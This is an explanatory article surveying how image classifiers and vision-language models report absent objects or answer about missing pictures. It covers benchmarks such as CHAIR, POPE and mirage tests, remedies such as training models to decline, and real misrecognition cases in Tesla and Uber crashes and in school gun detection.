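| Hummingbird in flight | 10 | 2 | −1 | 11 | 11 |
| Empty feeder | 10 | −7 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Before the correction, the model labels all three pictures "hummingbird". Afterwards, the empty feeder's hummingbird score is below 6, and another class scores highest. SpuFix can therefore remove that wrong label without producing a correct one.

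Other networks have different internal features, so the components of the robust ResNet-50 don't apply to them directly. For each spurious component, the program finds the combination of the other network's features that varies most closely with it over the class's training pictures, then removes the positive part of that combination. This requires no retraining or new labels.

On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. Some of the lost correct answers had relied on the surroundings, since the puck or the balance beam is often outside the cropped test picture. The AUC for "bookshop" rose from 0.332 to 0.932. At 0.332, the network usually gave other storefronts a higher probability of being a bookshop than it gave real bookshops.

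Stronger networks gained much less. ResNet-101 improved from 0.748 to 0.795, and every other ordinary network gained less than 0.03. ConvNeXt-L, after training on the full database, went from 0.910 to 0.913. The correction hardly changes accuracy, but it leaves most of the dependence in place.

The large gain on the robust network could reflect how the test pictures were chosen, because the researchers ranked the photographs by the same component values that SpuFix removes. However, Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50, which was not used to choose the pictures, improved almost as much, from 0.651 to 0.764, which suggests that the gain is real.

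The researchers also collected ten new pictures each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags, without using any network to choose them. The robust network labelled 21 of the 30 pictures as "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole", and SpuFix reduced this to 7. These pictures come closer than the main test set to measuring the error rate on unselected photographs. However, they cover only three classes, all with strong spurious features, and the results come from one rather inaccurate network.

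### Covering or painting over the object

Other researchers have removed the object from ordinary ImageNet pictures instead of searching for photographs that lack it. Fatima and colleagues erased the objects, filled in the gaps and gave the resulting backgrounds to a ConvNeXt classifier. The classes it still named best included basketball, volleyball, bearskin (the tall fur hat of ceremonial guards) and yellow lady's slipper (an orchid). Classes with small or off-centre objects tended to be easier to name, but the link was weak.

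They then pasted nine breeds of dog and a turtle onto backgrounds from the classes that were easiest to predict from background alone. When the animal was centred and filled a quarter of the picture, ResNet-50 classified 79.4 percent correctly on their own backgrounds and 35.6 percent on the misleading ones. It classified none correctly when the animal was at its smallest size and in the corner of a misleading background.

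Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, split the class score by place instead of by feature. Many networks describe each cell of a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, with a list of numbers. They average these lists over the grid and compute the class scores from the average. The last step only multiplies and adds, so scoring every cell separately and averaging the scores gives the same result:

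s = (s(1) + s(2) + … + s(49)) / 49

The separate scores for each cell show which parts of the picture support a class. Karjauv covered the object with a plain rectangle and counted the pictures in which the object's class still had the highest score in at least one background cell. Across five networks, this happened in 25 to 38 percent of pictures. For basketball and bearskin, the rate was 96 to 98 percent in two of the networks, Swin and MaxViT. The remaining evidence seemed to come from players and the court for basketball, and from military uniforms for bearskin.

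A picture counts towards these percentages if even one of its 49 cells matches, although the average over the grid may favour another class. The percentages are therefore not error rates for whole pictures. Each cell is also always assigned one of 1,000 classes, so even random assignment would produce a correct match in nearly 5 percent of pictures.

The rectangle can cause errors as well. Karjauv used an image generator to remove a garden spider from a picture of it in its web. ResNet-50 then correctly labelled the background cells "spider web". When a rectangle covered the place where the spider had been, some of those cells switched to "garden spider", even though the spider had already been removed. This is a single example, but the rectangle could also explain why, for some other classes such as the jacamar (a tropical bird), covering the object made the background more likely to support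 the object's class.

The rectangle is unlikely to be the main explanation for basketball, bearskin and the orchid, because Fatima and colleagues found the same classes without using a rectangle.

### Confidence from a tenth of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, removed much more than the object. Their program starts with a picture that a network classifies with high confidence and repeatedly blanks out the pixels that seem to matter least to the answer, stopping before the network's confidence falls below 90 percent. On average, Inception-v3 needed only 9 percent of an ImageNet picture to keep that confidence.

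The remaining pixels were mostly outside the object and often along the edges of the picture. They lay on the plate and table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were sky for a traffic light. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

*Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, MIT EECS's popular account of the work, describes the network as over 90 percent confident "using primarily image borders". The program kept whichever pixels preserved the answer, and these were concentrated along the borders, but the result doesn't show that a border alone would be enough for most pictures.

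A picture with nine tenths of its pixels blanked out is also unlike any photograph, and the program searches many subsets of pixels for one that works, so some of the subsets may exploit quirks of one network. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, a network correctly named 94.8 percent of pictures from only the 5 percent of pixels chosen for it. A second network of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, got only 25.8 percent right from the same pixels.

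Carter and colleagues argue that the selected pixels nonetheless carry information about the classes. They trained new networks on only the selected tenth of each ImageNet picture, and these correctly classified 71.4 percent of test pictures reduced in the same way, compared with 77.45 percent for the original network on whole pictures. But the original network was given each whole picture when it helped select the pixels, so the pattern of selected pixels may reveal that network's answer. The new networks could have learned to classify pictures from that pattern, which ordinary photographs don't contain.

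Four participants shown just the selected 5 percent of pixels correctly identified only 19 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing. The networks needed fewer pixels for their wrong answers than for their right ones, even though they were less confident when wrong. This suggests that reliance on small, scattered cues is associated with real mistakes.

Two remedies helped somewhat. Averaging the outputs of several networks raised both accuracy and the number of pixels needed for a confident answer, presumably because different networks rely on different cues. Blanking out a random fifth of the pixels in training and testing lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 92.5 to 91.0 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but raised it from 69.4 to 75.5 percent on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded ones.

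Carter blames the datasets more than the networks and suggests training on objects against uninformative backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues partly did this by training networks on random backgrounds, but those networks did worse on ordinary pictures.

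## Absent objects in captions and answers

In *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (Nautilus, 2018), the optics researcher Janelle Shane describes how Microsoft's Azure captioning service reported sheep in photographs of empty green fields. She enlarged one of the pictures and found no sheep. The service made the same mistake with every landscape of that type she tried. It also often mislabeled real animals in unusual places, identifying sheep indoors as cats, sheep on leashes as dogs, and goats in trees as birds or giraffes.

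These informal examples can't give an error rate, because Shane picked the pictures herself and doesn't say how many she tried. She also used a second program, NeuralTalk2, for most of the captions she posted on Twitter, so some of the misnamed animals may be NeuralTalk2's mistakes rather than Azure's.

Captioning programs that mention sheep in empty fields resemble classifiers that label empty bird feeders "hummingbird". But a captioning program can describe only the grass, whereas a classifier must pick one of its labels, so forced choice doesn't explain the sheep in the captions.

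### Counting absent objects in captions

Researchers call a false detection of this kind an object hallucination. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed a way to count them, called CHAIR. A program searches each caption for the 80 kinds of object that COCO's annotators labelled, treating synonyms such as "player" and "person" as the same. It counts an object as present if the annotators outlined it or if people mentioned it in their own captions of the picture. CHAIR consists of two shares:

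CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

For example, two programs captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone. One caption mentioned the woman, her phone and a bench, but there was no bench. The other mentioned only the woman and the phone. Counting repeats, the captions mentioned five objects, one of them absent, so CHAIRi is 20 percent. One of the two captions contained an error, so CHAIRs is 50 percent. CIDEr, a standard score comparing a caption's wording with that of human captions, was 0.87 for the caption with the bench and 0.54 for the accurate one.

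On ordinary COCO test pictures, captioning programs from 2018 mentioned an absent object in 7.4 to 17.7 percent of captions. Training a program to raise its CIDEr score often increased this share. For a program called TopDown, it rose from 8.4 to 13.6 percent. TopDown's share also rose from 8.4 to 11.3 percent when the test captions combined objects that never appeared together in the training captions.

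CHAIRs scores for short captions are hard to compare with scores for the long descriptions that newer models write. If each object mention independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, 14 percent of captions with three mentions will contain an error, as will 64 percent of descriptions with 20 mentions. CHAIR also doesn't count objects outside its 80 categories.

### Yes-or-no questions about absent objects

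Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of length. POPE, which Yifan Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, has questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" about 500 COCO photographs. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, explain how it works. Each picture comes with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The test has three versions, which differ only in the absent objects:

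- The random version draws them from all the kinds of object missing from the picture.
- The popular version uses the missing kinds that are most common in the dataset.
- The adversarial version uses the missing kinds that most often accompany the objects in the picture, as a keyboard might accompany a monitor.

The table gives the percentage of questions to which a model answered "yes", according to the original labels. For absent objects, every "yes" is a false detection.

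| Model | Present objects | Absent, random | Absent, popular | Absent, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 79.7 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 83.1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Ovis2-8B | 86.0 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 91.2 | 5.9 | 11.7 | 21.9 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 95.9 | 7.1 | 21.3 | 33.7 |
| Average of all 17 models | 86.6 | 2.8 | 9.1 | 14.7 |

The rise from random to popular suggests that models answer "yes" more readily for common objects. The further rise from popular to adversarial suggests that they also answer "yes" more readily when the image contains things that often appear with the object in question. The two effects are hard to separate completely because objects that appear with many others tend to be common.

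Some of the rise comes from faulty labels. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck every picture. Among the objects labelled present, 9.3 percent were absent and another 13.8 percent were unclear. One "motorcycle" was a scooter, for example. Labels for absent objects were better overall, but 9.5 percent of those in the adversarial version were wrong or unclear, compared with 1.6 percent in the random version. An object that usually belongs in a scene is more likely to be there unnoticed, as a person behind glass might be.

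The pattern remains after the labels are corrected, but it is weaker. With the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered "yes" to 4.0 percent of the random questions and 19.7 percent of the popular and adversarial ones. With the corrected labels, the figures are 6.9 and 17.6 percent. The corrections also moved this model from first to tenth place by average F1, while Ovis2-4B rose from third to first with 94.2 percent.

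A more recent result shows that POPE now has little room to measure further improvement. *SpecLook* (2026) tests a method that answers some questions after a single look at the picture and examines it further for others. By the original labels, 234 of the single-look answers were wrong. The corrected labels make 137 of these right and exclude 41 as unclear, and by these labels 98.0 percent of all single-look answers were right. The method selects which questions to answer this way, so its accuracy on the whole test may be lower.

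### Misread pixels, visual context and expected words

A program may report an absent object for at least three reasons. First, it may misread something in the picture. TopDown reported a cat lying beside a frisbee when the animal was something else, and CHAIR counts this as an absent cat. Second, the rest of the scene may suggest the object. Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioning programs tended to add a laptop to captions for pictures of cats and a chair to captions for pictures of dogs. Third, the words already written in the caption may suggest it. Most programs falsely reported a dining table more often than any other object, frequently after "sitting" or "top", as in "sitting on top of a table".

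To separate the effect of the picture from that of the words, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two more programs. One received only the picture and estimated the probability of each object. The other received only the preceding words and ranked possible next words. For each falsely reported object, they recorded the probability the first program gave it and the reciprocal of the rank the second gave its word, which is 1 for first place and 1/2 for second.

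In one case, a captioning program produced "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. A program given only the picture predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while one given only the words ranked "fork" first. The error therefore more likely came from the wording than from the picture.

The researchers then removed parts of TopDown one at a time. The versions that made more false reports tended to make errors that fitted the preceding words, while the better versions made errors that fitted the picture. Another captioning program's errors fitted the preceding words best at the start of training and the picture best at the end.

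This method can't separate errors caused by misread pixels from those caused by visual context. The program that received only the picture also learned from COCO, so it could predict a laptop from a cat without finding anything that looked like a laptop. Hosseini and colleagues isolated context better by asking about the same absent object in pictures with and without its usual surroundings. Researchers can isolate the effect of the wording by removing the picture.

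### Questions with no picture attached

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested models in *Mirage* with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 subject areas, with no pictures attached. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 also judged the answers. An answer counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any uncertainty.

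On average, the models gave such answers more than 60 percent of the time. When asked which bird a photograph showed, Gemini 3 Pro named a red-shouldered hawk and described the rusty bars on its chest. Three models were asked the same question about a planet or other object in the sky, and one answered Saturn, another Mars and the third the Moon.

The rate depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt also told models to rely on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90 and 100 percent. In the companies' ordinary chat services, the models noticed the missing picture more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" brought the mirages back. A typical user would therefore not see the 60 percent error rate. That figure is more relevant to software that sends questions to a model automatically, where a failed upload could produce a detailed answer about an image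 the model never received.

### What models score without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues also removed the pictures and videos from six widely used tests. Four models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. Some of their correct answers may have been guesses, so this figure doesn't show how many questions they could answer from the text. For example, one of the tests, VQA-RAD, has yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scores 70 percent on these with the scans would score about 50 percent by guessing at random, which is 71 percent of its usual accuracy.

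Still, the models did much better than chance. On MMMU-Pro, a four-option multiple-choice test of university subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 48 percent of the questions correctly without pictures and 76 percent with them. Guessing would give 25 percent.

Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without pictures was always larger than the amount the pictures added. Their own results for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope pictures, contradict this. The model scored 32 percent without pictures and 69 percent with them, so the pictures added 37 points.

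The questions evidently contain clues to the answers. The researchers took a small language model that can't process pictures and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every model that received the X-rays, and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. A high score on such a test therefore can't show that a model used the pictures.

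Asadi and colleagues tried to make tests harder to answer from text by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the picture. About a quarter of the questions remained. Much of that reduction could be due to lucky guesses, since three models guessing independently among four options would eliminate about 58 percent of the questions (1 − 0.75³).

The remaining questions are also unusually hard. With the pictures, GPT-5.1 got 15.4 percent of those left in MicroVQA right, less than the 20 percent that guessing among five options would give. Removing the questions where the expected answer is right leaves many where it is wrong. Asadi and colleagues say these scores are useful only for comparing the three models.

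### Black and mismatched pictures

The right picture could be missing because an upload failed or because a program sent a blank picture or the wrong one. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues tested blank and wrong pictures in June 2026 with 14 models and 19,004 samples. They paired each question with its own picture, another picture from the same collection, a picture from a different collection and a black rectangle.

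The reported mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0 percent are shares of all samples, including those with the right picture. Only three quarters of the samples had a wrong or black picture, so 75 percent is the highest possible rate. Among those samples alone, the rates are a third higher, ranging from 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 100 percent for several smaller models, with GPT-5.4 at 97 percent.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, checked only whether an answer expressed uncertainty. An answer that correctly described the wrong picture could therefore count as a mirage, which probably makes the rates too high.

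Miah and colleagues also asked the models to classify each picture as related to the question, unrelated or blank before answering. With this instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 15 percent of the wrong and black pictures and GPT-5.4 accepted 24 percent, while the older BLIP2 still accepted all of them. The strongest models can often detect a mismatch, but they don't reliably check for one unless the prompt requires it.

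### Two possible routes to the same answer

A model could answer without a picture by choosing the most likely words, or it could form something like an internal description of a picture and answer from that. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the picture was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention that it was missing. The gap may reflect a difference between these two ways of answering, but the instruction may also have changed how the model approached the question in other ways.

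Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They asked each question with and without its picture. They labelled the answer given with the picture "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model's answer without the picture was that it couldn't answer. They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activations while it had the picture.

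To stop the probes from relying on the topic, the researchers used differently labeled rephrasings of the same question about the same picture. On VQA-RAD, the probes were right 75 percent of the time for Ovis and 72 percent for Qwen, compared with 62 and 59 percent for a program that used only the text of the answers. Most of the probes did worse on the other two tests, whose questions contain more clues to the answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that models answer those questions partly from the text alone, but form false internal pictures for VQA-RAD.

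They call this a hypothesis, and their labels can't confirm it or rule it out. A model that uses the picture when it has one may still give the same answer without it, because it happened to guess right. Another probe compared the model's internal numbers with and without the picture and reached 97 percent for Ovis. That result is less impressive because the labels came from the same comparison, so the probe may partly have detected that the model had declined to answer without the picture.

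### Checking the picture before releasing an answer

Whichever route produces the answer, a separate program can check whether the picture fits the question and withhold the answer if it doesn't. Miah and colleagues built such a check from a CLIP model, which compares the question with small patches of the picture at each of its layers. For a relevant picture, the ten best-matching patches usually become more similar to the question in the later layers. The program combines four measurements:

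score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late similarity + 0.15 × (late − early similarity) + 0.10 × slope

The slope measures how steadily the similarity rises from layer to layer. If the score is too low, the system declines to answer. This lowered the mirage rate to 7.5 percent of all samples and 10 percent of those with a wrong or black picture.

The check also rejects some correct pictures. It sorted 83.5 percent of samples correctly into related, unrelated and blank, and 7.5 percentage points of the 16.5 percent it got wrong were mirages. If the other 9 points were all correct pictures that it rejected, it rejected 36 percent of the correct pictures. The true figure is lower if it sometimes confused unrelated pictures with blank ones. By the same calculation, the best combination of this check with others, including the model's own judgement, rejected at most 21 percent of the correct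 pictures.

A wrong picture is hardest to detect when it is the same kind of image as the right one. On one set of chest X-rays, the score separated right from wrong pictures no better than chance, presumably because a question about one chest X-ray fits most others. Following the similarity through the layers may also be unnecessary, since a single comparison of question and picture with SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, had an AUC of 0.908 on the whole test, compared with 0.880 for the layer-by-layer score.

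### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October 2026, trace mirages to the training loss. Suppose that a model ignores pictures and predicts answers as well as the questions allow. Its average loss exceeds that of the best model that uses the pictures by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The lowest average loss a model can reach equals the average uncertainty that remains about the answer given the information it uses. Suppose the answer to a question about the colour of grass is "green" in 95 percent of training examples and "brown" in the rest. A model that ignores the pictures can reach an average loss of 0.20, while one that reads them perfectly reaches 0. If both answers were equally common, the lowest loss without the pictures would be 0.69. Training therefore does little to make a model use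 the picture when the question makes the answer predictable.

Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so training doesn't penalise confident answers about them. In an experiment that supports this part of the explanation, further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions paired with their correct pictures raised its accuracy from 49.0 to 56.2 percent, but also raised the share of wrong and black pictures that led to a mirage from 44.7 to 96.4 percent.

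Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models on four versions of each question, using the same kinds of picture as Miah and colleagues. For the three invalid pictures, the correct response was to decline. They also trained the part of each model that connects pictures to text, teaching it to match each question with its own picture. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of invalid pictures that led to a mirage fell from 45.0–88.2 percent to 2.9–18.1 percent.

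The main judge had information about what each picture showed, so correctly describing the wrong picture didn't count as a mirage. But when people checked a sample of answers, they agreed with only about 60 percent of the mirages it had flagged, so the true rates are probably lower than measured, both before and after training.

The trained models also refused more questions that came with the correct picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.6 percent to an average of 14.8 percent over four training runs, with individual runs ranging from 3.5 to 25.0 percent. The lowest mirage rate, 2.9 percent, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that refused 44.3 percent of the questions with correct pictures.

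The next table compares remedies for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a smaller set of questions that the researchers used during development. All figures are percentages, and the trained model is from one of the four runs.

| Method | Mirages on invalid pictures | Valid pictures refused | Correct answers on valid pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 44.7 | 1.6 | 55.2 |
| Instruction to decline when necessary | 7.0 | 38.0 | not given |
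| Model first judges whether the picture fits | 0.8 | 71.4 | not given |
| Separate check with SigLIP | 6.0 | 25.8 | 38.4 |
| Check of the model's internal numbers | 5.4 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
| Training to decline | 6.0 | 29.2 | 45.4 |

The SigLIP check was as good as training at preventing mirages and refused slightly fewer valid pictures. The trained model gave more correct answers, probably because training also improved its answers, while a check can only discard them. On most of the other models, training resulted in fewer mirages than the SigLIP check did when both refused the same share of valid pictures.

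A user can also adjust the balance after training. Making the model in the table less likely to refuse lowered its refusals from 29.2 to 10.0 percent, while mirages rose from 6.0 to 10.3 percent. A lower refusal rate may suit a system for casual questions, but in a hospital a wrong answer about another patient's scan could do more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

The model learned to decline mainly in the situations it was trained on. Training with valid and black pictures eliminated mirages on black pictures, but the model still produced them for 91.6 percent of wrong pictures. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid pictures left the overall mirage rate at 77.3 percent.

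### Empty fields and missing pictures

Asadi and colleagues use "hallucination" for adding unsupported details to a real input and "mirage" for inventing the input itself. By these definitions, the sheep in the empty field are a hallucination, and the hawk in the missing photograph is a mirage.

In both errors, the model reports what usually accompanies the evidence it has, but the evidence differs in strength. Green fields make sheep more likely, and in the cow calculation even the best predictor reported a cow in an empty field. A question about the bird in a photograph makes a bird likely, but gives almost no reason to choose a red-shouldered hawk over thousands of other species. A model that weighed this evidence correctly would give any one species a low probability.

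The remedies also differ. A model should ask for a missing photograph, but if it is asked about sheep in a picture of an empty field, it should answer that there are none. A check for mismatched pictures would probably not catch the second case, because an empty field fits a question about sheep quite well.

Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other. They tested their trained model on HallusionBench, which measures whether answers depend on what pictures show. Its score rose from 56.2 percent before training to 56.7 percent after, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also trained a model on an existing dataset that teaches models to reject false statements about real pictures, and it still produced a mirage for 73.9 percent of invalid pictures. They ran most of these tests on a single model, so the two problems may be more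 closely linked in others.

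## Misrecognition in cars and security cameras

Researchers who test a classifier can change one thing at a time and count the errors. Accident investigators have only a single event and whatever data the machine stored, so they can often establish what a system's output was but not what caused it.

### The trailer and the bright sky

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on a highway near Williston, Florida, drove into the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across its lanes. The car passed under the trailer, and the impact tore off its roof and killed the driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed. A common explanation is that the car's camera couldn't tell the white trailer from the bright sky behind it.

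The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). For the last 95 seconds before the crash, the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead. The car's data contain no sign that the system identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. In object detection, this failure is called a miss. Collision warning and automatic braking were both switched on, but neither activated, and the car hit the trailer at 74 miles per hour.

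The evidence is mixed on whether the light contributed to the crash. The weather was clear, and the sun was high and behind the car, so it wasn't shining into the camera. A driver who saw the crash from behind the truck said that glare was not a problem. But the sun would have lit the side of the trailer facing the car, and a white surface in full sun can blend into a bright sky even without glare. The images the NTSB recovered from the car's memory card don't settle the question because they came from an earlier, unrelated event.

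Radar is another reason for doubt, because a trailer's colour does not affect it. Tesla used both cameras and radar until it began to drop the radar in mid-2021, according to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). If the 2015 car had both, the bright sky can explain only why the camera missed the trailer.

The system may also have been poorly suited to the situation. The NTSB describes Autopilot as following the vehicle ahead and braking for slower ones, but this trailer was sideways across the road. The report discusses the collision warning and automatic braking under "Factors Not Affecting the Crash", which suggests that the NTSB didn't consider their failure to activate a malfunction. The bright sky is therefore a possible but unconfirmed contributing cause.

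The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. The NTSB didn't include the trailer's colour or the light in the probable cause. Tesla later updated the software to warn drivers sooner when they take their hands off the wheel. This makes drivers more likely to notice a trailer but doesn't help the car detect one.

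In a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, another Tesla went under a semitrailer and lost its roof. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), investigators estimated the truck's speed from the car's forward-camera video, which they could hardly have done if the light had hidden the truck. The crash shows that a car can hit a trailer that its camera recorded, though it isn't direct evidence about the light in Williston.

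### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

The link between light and crashes is clearer for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a newer Tesla system that also requires a driver to supervise it. NHTSA has been investigating FSD since October 2024, following four crashes that it says happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian.

FSD relies on cameras alone. Since Tesla began to remove radar, it has used a separate program, the degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The alleged defect is in this program. Failing to detect poor visibility and driving on is a different failure from missing an object in glare. It resembles the confident answers that vision-language models give about black pictures.

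NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the number of crashes under investigation had grown to nine by March 2026. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either didn't recognise the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes identified during the investigation, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

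Tesla began developing an improved version of the detection program on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Tesla has also described a feature called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the camera's problem with glare. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars. Using the sensor's raw measurements could preserve detail that is lost when software converts them into an ordinary picture. It couldn't recover clipped highlights, and it would help little if fog or dust blocked the light before it reached the lens.

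The nine crashes can't be converted into an error rate because NHTSA doesn't say how far cars using FSD drive in glare or fog. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have left some crashes uncounted. The agency has since asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but a rate for poor visibility would also require the mileage in those conditions.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contained 24 requests to Tesla. One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents. Another request concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more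 real cases of poor visibility.

The investigation is now in its second stage, an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* says this stage means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem. It is not a finding that the cars are defective. The most recent filing, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those on the individual crashes, photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as an engineering analysis.

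The link between poor visibility and these crashes is based on the regulator's review of incident data, so it is better supported than the bright-sky explanation of the Williston crash. The exact cause of each crash is not public. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents in NHTSA's file were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

### A pedestrian away from a crossing

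At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and street lights lit the road, which was dry.

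Darkness is an unlikely explanation because the car didn't depend on cameras alone. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), citing the NTSB's findings, reports that the car combined a camera with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Neither radar nor lidar needs street lighting. The radar first registered Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she had not yet entered the car's lane, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

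The system detected her but misclassified her. It first labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and never labelled her a pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path.

The car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour (18 metres per second), so it was roughly 100 metres away when the radar detected her and 21 metres away when the system last labelled her. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 23 metres to stop a car from that speed, even if it starts at once. By the time of the last label, the car could hardly have stopped in time, although prompt braking would have made the impact much slower.

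The changing labels mattered because the system used them to predict where objects would go. A vehicle usually follows its lane, for example, and a pedestrian at a crosswalk is likely to cross. The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". The NTSB, quoted in Streetsblog USA (2019), said the system "was unable to correctly predict the path" of an object whose label kept changing.

The report attributes part of the problem to the system's design, which "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". An NTSB document quoted by NBC Boston goes further, stating that the system couldn't classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk.

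This is an error of context, but it differs from the errors of a classifier that has learned to expect cows on grass. For that classifier, a clear enough view of the animal can outweigh the evidence from the background. Excluding a label away from crosswalks has the same effect as setting its prior odds to zero, so no amount of evidence can raise them. A better camera or more training pictures would not have overridden that assumption, but engineers can remove it directly once they know it is there.

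After the crash, Uber changed its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is Uber's own claim about a crash it had already studied in detail, so it doesn't show how the new software would handle other unexpected situations.

The sequence of labels and the missing provision for jaywalkers are established findings. It is less certain that the right label alone would have saved her, because the system would also have had to predict her path and brake in time. The system might not have needed the label at all, since any object moving steadily towards the car's lane is a reason to slow down.

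### Why most alarms for rare objects are false

In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, reportedly raised an alarm over a snack bag. Even a very accurate system is likely to raise false alarms like this, because so few of the images it examines contain guns.

Suppose that a system checks a million sightings of people and that one of them involves a real gun. It detects 99 percent of guns and wrongly raises an alarm for one harmless sighting in 10,000. On average, it will produce 0.99 real alarms and 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. In general, with g for the share of checks that involve a gun, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

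share of alarms that are real = g·d / (g·d + (1 − g)·f)

The next table shows which of the three numbers matters most:

| Guns per million checks | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% |
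| 100 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50% |

Even perfect detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about the frequency of guns. These figures are invented for illustration, and a school can't work out its own share without knowing the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the frequency of guns. A supplier that states only a detection rate of 99 percent has left out the false-alarm rate, which mostly determines how useful an alarm is.

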